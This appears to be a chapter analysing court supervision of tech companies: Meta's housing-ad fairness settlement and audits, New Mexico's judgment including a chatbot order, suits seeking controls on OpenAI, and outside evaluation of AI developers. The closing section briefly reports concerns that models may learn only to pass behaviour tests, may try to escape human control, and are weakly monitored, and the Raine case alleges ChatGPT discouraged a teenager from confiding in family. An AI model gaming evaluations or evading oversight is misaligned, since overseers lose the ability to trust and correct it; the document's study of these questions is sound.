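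Those algorithms run an auction whenever a user is about to see an advertisement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that this user will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta then adds a quality score, and the advertisement with the highest total wins. A landlord might ask to reach everyone in a city, but white users will see the advertisement more often if Meta predicts that they are more likely to click. This can happen without the landlord intending it or knowing about it.

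The government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the company's predictions relied partly on sex and race. It also objected to tools that let advertisers select people by such traits or find users who resembled their existing audience. Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an entry in a database of civil rights lawsuits, describes the case as the first federal suit to challenge algorithmic bias under the Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but signed a settlement the day the suit was filed. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act. It also stopped using the look-alike tool for housing and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System.

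Neither the system nor its targets existed when the two sides settled. The settlement would have run only to the end of 2022 if they had not agreed on targets, according to a letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension, and the judge adopted the targets as an order. Setting the targets later gave Meta's engineers time to learn what the system could do, and negotiating them gave Meta a say in how hard they would be.

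### How the system changes who sees an advertisement

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system they built at Meta. It counts an advertisement's impressions (the times users see it) by sex and estimated race. Users report their sex, and Meta estimates their race from surname and postal area using census figures. Meta adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out one person's race from them.

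When the advertisement next enters an auction, one program checks which sex has received too few impressions and another does the same for race. Each also receives a summary of the user's past activity that excludes sex and race. Both programs have been trained on past results to identify the kinds of user whose impressions tend to correct the imbalance. If both select a higher bid, the system raises the bid by a fixed multiple, enough to win the auction about 40% of the time. Otherwise it leaves the bid unchanged or, in a stronger version, lowers it enough that the advertisement comes last about 85% of the time.

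Leaving race out of the user summary is legally appealing because the government had accused Meta of using race. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the result is the same as using sex and race directly.

In a two-week live test, the stronger version reduced the number of advertisements with a large sex imbalance by 76% and the number with a large racial imbalance by 54%. Simulations had suggested reductions of 92% and 68%, so a judge who relied on them would have set the targets too high.

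### Variance and coverage

Variance measures the imbalance in one advertisement. It compares each group's share of the eligible audience with its share of the impressions:

Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible to see a landlord's advertisement. Meta gives more weight to people who see more advertisements, so if the women each saw 60 in the past 30 days and the men 40, the eligible shares are 60% and 40% rather than 50% each. If Meta then shows the landlord's advertisement 1,440 times to women and 560 times to men, the delivered shares are 72% and 28%. Each differs from the eligible share by 12 points, and the variance is half the sum of these differences, or 12%. Moving 40 impressions from women to men would reduce it to 10%.

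Coverage is the percentage of advertisements whose variance is at or below a chosen threshold. If Meta ran five advertisements with variances of 12%, 9%, 8%, 4% and 3%, its coverage would be 80% at the 10% threshold and 40% at the 5% threshold.

An advertisement can pass under this formula even if it excludes a small group entirely. If black users made up 8% of an eligible audience and received none of the impressions, with the other groups sharing the difference, the variance would be 8%, which is within the 10% threshold.

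### Targets and results

Meta had to meet separate coverage targets for sex and estimated race, at both thresholds. The targets rose twice during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's results every four months. The table compares the targets with the results for advertisements with at least 300 impressions. Its figures come from Guidehouse's first (2023), second (2023) and fifth (2024) reports, all titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

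| Share of advertisements | Jan–Apr 2023: target / result | May–Aug 2023: target / result | May–Aug 2024: target / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% by sex | 80.6% / 87.6% | 84.8% / 93.5% | 90.2% / 93.7% |
| Within 5% by sex | 68.5% / 78.1% | 73.4% / 86.7% | 78.3% / 86.3% |
| Within 10% by estimated race | 69.7% / 75.6% | 74.0% / 80.1% | 80.1% / 83.8% |
| Within 5% by estimated race | 48.5% / 52.1% | 52.6% / 57.6% | 56.8% / 64.0% |

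Meta also had to meet slightly higher targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and did so in all three periods. Guidehouse found that Meta also passed in the two intervening periods, although Guidehouse's early 2024 figures left out some housing advertisements that advertisers had placed in more than one category.

Meta improved its scores faster than any prison or police department in the earlier sections. By August 2023 it had already reached the final level of every target, matching two of them exactly, but the settlement then required it only to maintain those levels for almost three more years. Even in 2024, about one advertisement in six had a variance by race above 10%.

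### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse for the job, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm. Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a table listing each housing advertisement, with the impressions for each group and the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the coverage, and its figures matched Meta's to the decimal place every time. That ruled out mistakes in the final calculation, but it couldn't show whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly.

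Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions, so it tested Meta's methods on synthetic data. It made up about 10,000 people by pairing surnames with postal areas from the census, and assigned them invented advertisements. Guidehouse then ran the data through its own version of the calculation, while Meta ran it through the real one. The two versions sorted people by race in nearly the same way. Guidehouse classed 703 people as black and Meta classed 686 on average, a difference Meta attributed to the privacy noise.

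The tests also showed that the scores were sensitive to technical choices such as adding noise. Without noise, 54.2% of the invented advertisements were within 5% variance by race, compared with 32.9% with Meta's noise. In 30 runs on identical data, one advertisement's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. The noise usually made Meta's score worse, so it is an unlikely way to cheat.

The rule for assigning race could have helped Meta more. Meta assigned people to a group when their estimated probability of belonging to it was at least 50%, a cutoff Guidehouse accepted because researchers, regulators and banks commonly use it. When Guidehouse required 60% in its own noise-free calculations, coverage at the 10% threshold fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. Those calculations used invented people, not Meta's users, so they don't show what Meta's real score would have been under a stricter rule. They do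 show that the choice of probability cutoff, which few judges would notice, can change a company's score by more than the margin by which it passes.

Another limit was that Meta did not store the full eligible audience for each advertisement after drawing a sample of up to 5,000 users, later 6,000. Guidehouse could test the sampling method on invented data, but it couldn't recount a real audience.

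On paper, the government had stronger powers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify its compliance, and that the judge would settle disputes about what to hand over. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated in November 2025, lists no such dispute and no entries after January 2023.

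### A test with paired advertisements

Imana and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system from outside. They bought each advertisement twice, declaring one copy as housing to switch the system on and leaving the other undeclared. Meta may reject undeclared housing advertisements, so they used six advertisements for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran each pair on three audiences to test for differences by race and three to test for differences by sex, for 36 pairs in all. They budgeted $20 for each copy, or $1,440 in total.

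The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. Meta tells advertisers the location of the people who see an advertisement but not their race, so the researchers chose only black voters in some parts of the state and only white voters in others. They could then infer race from location.

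The system reduced variance. In the race tests, all 18 advertisements had a variance above 10% without it, but with it all were below 10% and 15 were below 5%. It made less difference to variance by sex, because 15 of the 18 advertisements were already below 5% without it.

This result is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that had the system switched on. Those advertisements were therefore bound to look close to the baseline. But the estimate, 42% black and 58% white, was almost the same as the make-up of the voters whom Meta had matched to real accounts, which makes the finding much more credible.

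Alongside this improvement, the same budget reached 9.82% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests of the hair product, both of the groups being compared saw less of the advertisement. Lawyers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap without helping the group that was behind. If Meta uses the stronger version of its system, the cuts to bids may be part of the reason, since they are much more likely to make an advertisement lose an auction than the increases are to make it win. The two copies in each pair were also shown to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers could have affected the results for individual pairs.

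The researchers tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for black women, black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group, and at a lower cost, than Meta's system did, so the extra cost wasn't inevitable. But a court might hesitate to order a separate campaign for each race, because that is close to what the government had sued Meta for allowing.

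### What the targets left out

Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. Its variance measure is based on impressions instead of people. If half of an advertisement's eligible audience is women, Meta could show it once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero.

An advertisement with 1,000 impressions also counts as much towards coverage as one with a million, so Meta could have met its targets on small advertisements while the largest ones failed. The final race target let Meta leave 19% of advertisements above 10% variance. When the researchers examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the impressions. Impressions may be less concentrated among housing advertisements, and the researchers did not find that Meta had taken advantage of this. Guidehouse could have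 used the data it already had to check whether the failures were mostly large advertisements.

The complaint alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well as by race and sex, but the targets covered only sex and estimated race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the targets did not account for combinations of traits. An advertisement could be balanced by sex and by race while reaching very few black women.

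Timmaraju and colleagues, engineers at Meta, had already argued that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline because the advertiser chooses it before Meta's ranking software plays any part, and because Meta's rules restrict that choice. This is a good answer to anyone who wants every advertisement's audience to match the general population, but it doesn't justify counting impressions instead of people.

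### Why the judge had so little to do

Judge John Koeltl approved the settlement, granted a nine-day extension and adopted the targets. The case was easy to supervise because it concerned one kind of harm, which the two sides had agreed to measure with one formula. Meta's own systems could calculate the score for every advertisement. The judge did not have to decide how many clicks an advertiser should lose to make delivery fairer, because the engineers made that trade-off and the advertisers who lost clicks were not in court.

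Meta also cooperated, whereas it fought New Mexico's suit. It extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not cover, and announced the extension in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). Imana and colleagues also tested the extension, by declaring the hair product advertisement as a job or credit offer. Black users then received 55–60% of the impressions, close to the 60–65% they received with the system off. They received 43–44% when the researchers declared the advertisement as housing.

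That comparison is the best evidence that the court order itself mattered. The company and the advertisement were the same, but only the housing version had legally binding targets. However, the comparison tested one advertisement on three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for treating jobs and credit differently.

### After the settlement expired

The settlement ended on a fixed date, so it avoided the decades of supervision common in prison and school cases. But Meta didn't have to prove that it had solved the problem, or promise to keep the system, before its obligations ended. It is unclear whether Meta still uses the system for housing advertisements. As of July 2026, the latest update on its page about the system was from December 2023.

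The published scores stop much earlier, in August 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports and dates from January 2025. The department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, where the local federal prosecutors posted news of the case, dates from the same month. Neither page gives results for the later four-month periods, at least five of which ended before the settlement did.

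If Meta switched the system off, landlords and tenants would be unlikely to notice. Researchers could probably detect the change by repeating the hair product test, which would cost about $120 for three audiences.

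## Lawsuits that ask judges to control AI chatbots and model development

Meta accepted the housing targets in a settlement, but it went to trial when New Mexico sued over harm to children, and lost. On 6 August 2026 a state judge ordered Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram treat young users in the state. One of his orders limits what Meta's AI chatbots may do. Florida and several private plaintiffs have asked judges for other controls on AI companies, including a halt to the development of new models, but courts may never grant these requests.

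### Treating a platform as a polluting factory

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by misleading young people about the risks of its platforms. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalties came to $375 million. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal claim against someone who unreasonably interferes with a right everybody shares, such as the use of a river. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance.

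Meta's lawyers argued for a narrow remedy by comparing the company to a factory that pollutes the air. They said a court could make the factory stop its emissions but couldn't close it, obstruct its production or make it treat illnesses that the smoke had not caused. Judge Biedscheid accepted the comparison but used it to rule against Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) treats the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. It classifies the harm as public because its effects reached schools, hospitals and the police.

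Some of the strongest evidence came from Meta's own files. According to a 2019 document, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The evidence on mental health was more open to dispute. The state's expert estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. That estimate covers every company's platforms and draws on a survey, which can't easily rule out that unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Meta's experts testified that the research did not definitively show that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought they had looked at too little of the evidence.

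### What Meta has to do

Most of the orders last five years and apply only to accounts in New Mexico. For users under 18, Meta must:

- stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, except for urgent alerts and messages from people the user is connected to
- hide the number of "likes" on posts unless a parent agrees to show it
- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month
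- never recommend their accounts to adults they aren't connected to, and block messages from those adults.

Biedscheid wrote that he was largely adopting Meta's own proposals on addictive use. The time limit of 90 hours a month is loose, since it averages about three hours a day and a teenager could use most of it in two weeks. It would still restrain the heaviest users, because the top 1% of the state's teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on the site, or about 145 hours a month.

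Meta must also pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment. The state's expert had planned for 15 years of spending. Biedscheid cut that to five years, because a longer plan would pay for harms that did not yet exist, and reduced the amount further to account for the share of the harm that other companies had caused. In May, Hughes (2026) had reported in *Meta concerned about timing in New Mexico case* that Meta was worried about having to pay $3.7 billion and redesign its platforms.

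The judge relies on Meta's own reports to learn whether it complies. The company must file a public report on every requirement each June and December, and he can hold a hearing on any part of the report. State officials may ask other agencies or outside experts to review Meta's compliance. Meta must also keep its research data available to academics, and university review boards will decide who qualifies. That could give the state independent evidence, as the tests of housing advertisements did, but researchers choose their own subjects and may never study what the judge needs to know.

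The judgment requires Meta to report the rate at which it detects new images of child sexual abuse, and to improve that rate by at least 5% within five years. A detection rate is the share of all such images that the company finds, and nobody knows how many it misses, so Meta will have to estimate the total. The judgment doesn't define the rate or specify whether 5% means five percentage points. If Meta now detects 60% of the images, the target could be 63% or 65%. A low first estimate of the rate would make either target easier to reach. Unlike the housing settlement, this target has no formula, fixed thresholds or outside firm to check the arithmetic.

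### The order about chatbots

Three paragraphs of Biedscheid's 67-page judgment deal with chatbots. Meta had argued throughout the case that teenagers work hard to get around its safety tools, yet it claimed to be surprised that they misused its chatbots. Biedscheid found the misuse entirely predictable. He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised exchanges between its chatbots and users under 18, and to stop adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an exchange with a minor.

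The order suits a judge who knows little about AI because it forbids a result and leaves the method to Meta, which could retrain the model, filter its answers or switch the chatbots off for minors. The order will also still make sense after Meta replaces the model, whereas a rule about a particular filter might be obsolete in a year.

No filter is perfect, but the order sets no acceptable failure rate. About 195,000 New Mexico teenagers used Instagram each month in early 2024. If a tenth of them sent a chatbot ten messages a day, and one message in a hundred invited a romantic reply, a filter that stopped 99.5% of those replies would still let through about ten a day. On a strict reading, Meta would violate the order every day, even with a filter that most engineers would consider very good. A judge would probably be reluctant to hold a company in contempt for that, so the real standard will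 emerge only when someone brings a complaint.

The meaning of "romantic" is also unclear. A chatbot that plays a 15-year-old's boyfriend is plainly covered. One that helps the same user write a love poem or rehearse asking a classmate to a dance probably isn't, but a cautious company might block all three. The teenagers who would be wrongly refused were not represented in the case, as Horowitz would have predicted. Meta also has to determine which users are under 18. If it believes a user is a minor but can't estimate an exact age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise.

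### What the judge refused to order

The state wanted Meta to change its recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and accounts that each person sees. The state's expert on the algorithms, Arvind Narayanan, testified that Meta trained them mainly to keep people engaged and could train them for other goals, such as education or well-being. Biedscheid refused to order the changes. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought that granting them would be like putting the factory in receivership.

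The judge wrote that he was granting no relief on the design of the algorithms, but he did restrict their output. He had found that in cases of grooming and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) the worst harm came from algorithms that introduced adults to minors, and he banned those introductions. An inspector can check compliance by opening test accounts and looking at the recommendations. Changing an algorithm's goal is a much more polycentric problem, because it alters every user's feed at once and somebody has to decide how much enjoyment or free expression to give up for well-being. The state might have done better to propose a measure, such as a maximum share of posts about self-harm in a teenager's feed, though the judge had other objections that a number would not have resolved.

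Biedscheid also did not ban autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep showing users new videos and posts without being asked. He agreed that these features help make the platforms "irresistibly compelling" for many teenagers. But Meta's rivals use the same features and were not part of the case. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. He thought an order against Meta alone might seriously damage its ability to compete, and that legislators or regulators should set rules for the whole industry. Instead of a ban, he ordered warnings, information screens for new users and a public education campaign.

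This reasoning is hard to apply consistently. Rival apps send notifications too, and a 90-hour limit that applies only to Meta could hurt its business more than losing autoplay would. Biedscheid's stronger reason for the distinction was that notifications and like counts have less to do with how Meta presents other people's posts.

Finally, the state asked for a child safety monitor. Biedscheid wrote that a factory's monitor would normally measure known pollutants and report whether they were within satisfactory levels. The state's proposed monitor was like one who would choose the pollutants, set the levels and decide whether the factory should make a different product. Biedscheid had much the same concern as Judge Pauley, who had refused to let a monitor write binding rules for New York's public housing. He also doubted that one monitor could be useful on subjects as different as school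 materials and image detection.

That is a good argument against the monitor New Mexico proposed, but a weaker one against having any monitor. The judge could have appointed someone only to measure, and police monitors commonly work in teams with different specialists. He partly acknowledged this by reserving the power to appoint a monitor or special master later, if one requirement causes so many disputes that bringing each to court becomes a burden. The chatbot ban and the detection rate are the requirements most likely to do so.

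### The legal limits on a design order

Two laws about speech influenced nearly every refusal by judges. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government control of expression, including by courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. Without it, a company might be sued over every defamatory comment on its site.

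Meta argued that Section 230 barred the state's whole nuisance claim. Biedscheid disagreed, because the state was suing over features that Meta itself had designed. Other courts had made the same distinction. A federal appeals court, for example, had let a suit proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. But Biedscheid concluded that ordering Meta to change its algorithms would probably violate both Section 230 and the First Amendment, even if the state proved the design was harmful, because it would change how Meta displays other people's posts.

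An appeals court might not accept both Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons for refusing to intervene in Meta's algorithms. A 2024 ruling that Biedscheid relied on treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't protect. If that ruling is right, Section 230 is a poor reason for the refusal and the First Amendment is a better one, because Meta's recommendations are also its own speech.

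Section 230 applies less clearly to chatbots than to social media, because it covers information that someone else provides and a chatbot composes its own answers. A company could argue that the chatbot assembles those answers from other people's writing. Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. Biedscheid did not discuss Section 230 or the First Amendment when he imposed the chatbot ban, so Meta may well raise both on appeal.

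The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act was another obstacle. It requires a parent's consent before a website knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13, and the rules under it count tracking as collection. Biedscheid thought reliable age checks were "the key" to making the platforms safe, but concluded that he couldn't order Meta to collect the data those checks would need. The Federal Trade Commission had announced in early 2026 that it would not always enforce the act against companies that check ages. But the agency could reverse that policy, and the act had not changed.

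The judge settled for measures that Meta had proposed, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must ask for proof of age when its systems predict that a user is under 13, and mark the account for deletion if the user provides none within 30 days. It must also try to build a better prediction model within two years. The privacy law limits the data Meta can use for training, which restricts both what its engineers can do and what the judge can order.

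Biedscheid also had authority over only one company's accounts in one state. Phone companies and app stores might know a user's age, but they were not parties to the case. He predicted that strict checks on Facebook and Instagram alone would send children to other platforms. He pointed out that legislatures had made the rules on young people's use of social media in Britain, the European Union and Australia.

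These limits matter more for the model behind a chatbot than for the chatbot's settings. Meta can turn off romantic conversations for accounts in New Mexico and leave them on in Texas. But companies train a large model once and use it everywhere, because training a separate one for each state would be extremely expensive. A state court that controlled the training would in practice also be deciding how the model is trained for people in other states and countries.

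### Reactions and Meta's appeal

The New Mexico Department of Justice's briefing for state legislators, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), presents the judgment as the first to hold a social media company "financially and structurally accountable" for products that endanger children. It lists "rigorous age verification" among the reforms, but a note on the same slide says the court did not require strict age checks and left that choice to the legislature. The note is closer to what Judge Biedscheid wrote. The department wants legislators to make strict checks mandatory.

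Meta promised to appeal, according to Fortune (2026). The company says it works hard to keep people safe. The penalty and the fund total $942 million, less than six days' profit at its 2025 rate of about $60 billion a year, so the money alone gives it little reason to change. The threat of similar orders in other states is probably a stronger reason.

The nuisance claim itself is a promising target for a challenge. Biedscheid cited earlier New Mexico cases about a junkyard, a horse corral and a sewage plant, but found no case in the state that had created a fund like this one. Courts elsewhere disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it feared that nuisance claims could otherwise apply to almost any product. In 2025 a federal appeals court took a broader view of West Virginia's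 law, holding that courts can order a defendant in a nuisance case to pay to repair the harm.

If Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment, the five-year supervision period pauses during the appeal, so Meta can't use it up by litigating. Judge Mehta also tried to prevent this tactic in the Google search case.

In October 2026 Meta lost a separate New Mexico case. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that a different judge ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The jury had counted 43,899,720 violations, which would have cost Meta about $219 billion at the maximum penalty.

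### What Meta accepted in a settlement

Less than three weeks after Biedscheid's ruling, Meta settled similar claims by most of the other states. The California Attorney General's office and three other states, whose cases were going first, had been in trial against Meta since 18 August. Meta agreed to settle in the trial's second week, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). Meta did not admit wrongdoing. *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026) gives the main terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had earlier held Apple in contempt, entered the consent decree on 26 August, according to PPC Land.

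| | New Mexico: ordered after trial | Other states: agreed in settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One state | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories |
| Teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Generally two hours a day, with no access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Recommended posts | No change | Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalised |
| Who checks | Meta reports to the court and the state | An independent auditor reports to a committee of attorneys general |
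| Length | Five years | Ten years for most terms |
| Money | $942 million | Up to $17.1 billion |

The settlement includes an outside auditor and a change to the feed, both of which Biedscheid had refused to impose. The auditor can examine Meta's data and systems and interview its staff, and will publish summaries of its findings. Because Meta consented, no court had to decide whether the First Amendment allows the government to require a different kind of feed.

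*Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Torrez had hoped for more from a national agreement and thinks this one doesn't go as far as what New Mexico had already won. (The $18 billion includes a separate settlement with Texas.) His criticism is reasonable for some individual protections, but the other states got a stricter time limit and a much better way to find out whether Meta obeys. The settlement also doesn't cover other companies, so a teenager who reaches the two-hour limit can still open TikTok.

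### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida has asked for a far more ambitious order. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and accused it of encouraging young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, which would take effect before any trial. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would bar OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing AI models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

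At the end of September, the court had not granted Florida's request for a temporary injunction. A plaintiff must usually show irreparable harm and a likelihood of winning the case, and the court has far less evidence at this stage than it would after a trial. Biedscheid had more than 21,000 pages of testimony when he refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, and Florida is asking a judge to intervene much more deeply and much earlier.

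A judge can understand an order to halt development without understanding how a model works, but the conditions for starting again are harder. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, describes a pause that would last until additional safety measures are in place. Somebody would have to decide which measures are enough. The judge would need to know a great deal about AI safety to make that decision, and letting the third party make it would grant the power that Biedscheid and Pauley refused to give a monitor.

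A judge would also need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models with further training, sometimes to make them safer. A broad definition could block a fix for the behaviour that Florida complains about, while a narrow one would let OpenAI make large changes to a model under its old name. Google and the government had a similar dispute over how to define an AI product.

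The request also fits the alleged harm poorly. A model that OpenAI hasn't released can't have encouraged a young Floridian to commit a crime, so a ban on release in Florida would address the complaint more directly than a ban on development. An unreleased model could be dangerous in other ways, for instance if it attacked other organisations' computers, but a state would need different evidence to show that. A ban on development would also impose Florida's decision on the rest of the country. A court with authority over a company can order it to act outside the state, but the US Constitution limits how far one state may control business in the others.

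*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) treats the restriction on minors as the second half of the same motion. This half is a much more ordinary request, because it concerns OpenAI's existing product and users in Florida, and a court could state it in one sentence. OpenAI would still have to identify minors, and the privacy law that constrained Biedscheid would apply to users under 13. A complete ban would also stop teenagers from using ChatGPT for homework. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, because minors have free-speech rights too. Florida would have to explain why a narrower rule, such as New Mexico's ban on one kind of conversation, isn't enough.

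### Requests from families and other users

Private plaintiffs have made more detailed demands about design. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They asked the court to award damages and order changes to ChatGPT, including requirements that it verify users' ages, refuse to answer questions about suicide methods, automatically end conversations about them, and alert parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts. An independent monitor would audit OpenAI's compliance every three months.

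OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said in November 2025 that Raine had broken its terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had introduced parental controls in September, a month after the suit. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and publicity had some influence, but no court had ordered the controls.

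An auditor could test several of the family's demands by sending ChatGPT a fixed set of questions and counting the refusals. It is harder to know whether the rules would help. Ending a conversation denies the user a dangerous answer, but it may also cut off someone who was about to accept advice to call a helpline. Alerting parents could save a child's life, but it could also endanger a child whose parents are violent. A judge who wrote the family's list into an injunction would decide these questions for millions of users.

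Bereaved families may also have trouble getting an injunction. In federal court, a plaintiff who wants one must show a risk of future harm to himself. That rule defeated Adolph Lyons, the motorist whom Los Angeles police had choked, and it could defeat the families too. State courts are often more flexible, and a state attorney general doesn't usually have this problem. Families can also accept money and drop their demands for design changes. That may be the right choice for them, but it leaves other users with no order to enforce.

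In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in California in April 2026, the plaintiff made a much narrower request. She alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her, and that OpenAI had ignored warnings about him. She asked for an emergency order requiring the company to block his account, stop him from opening new ones, tell her if he tried, and preserve his chat records. Her lawyers said that OpenAI agreed to suspend the account but not to her other requests. A judge could supervise most of this without knowing anything about machine learning. The hard part would be keeping a determined person from opening another account, which would depend on how well OpenAI can identify its users.

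A group of anonymous users sought a halt before Florida did. In June 2023 they sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the personal data used to train ChatGPT. In *P.M. v. OpenAI* they asked for a temporary freeze on commercial development and for an independent "AI Council" that would approve products before release. They withdrew the suit within three months, before any judge ruled on the request.

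## Whether the methods of institutional reform carry over to AI development

Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing new models until safeguards are in place, and the anonymous users who sued in 2023 wanted an "AI Council" to approve products. Either plan would need someone who can tell a judge when a model is safe enough. Judges who reformed jails and police departments could usually find people who knew what a decent institution looked like. They could also assume that the institution would still be recognisable when the monitor reported on it, and that if a record was false, a person had made it and could be questioned. All three conditions are less likely to hold for an AI company, although some features of software make a judge's job easier.

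### What outside experts can learn

In the prison cases, courts hired former prison managers and borrowed standards from the corrections profession. AI has experts but far fewer agreed standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the models to behave well or only to pass the tests.

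METR's reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are the best evidence of what outsiders can learn from inside an AI developer. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 standard tests and answers to a questionnaire. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

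In October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they thought the company's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

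METR had much better access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

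Access to internal documents matters because a judge who saw only the public version of Anthropic's August report would have been more reassured than the company's own staff were. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

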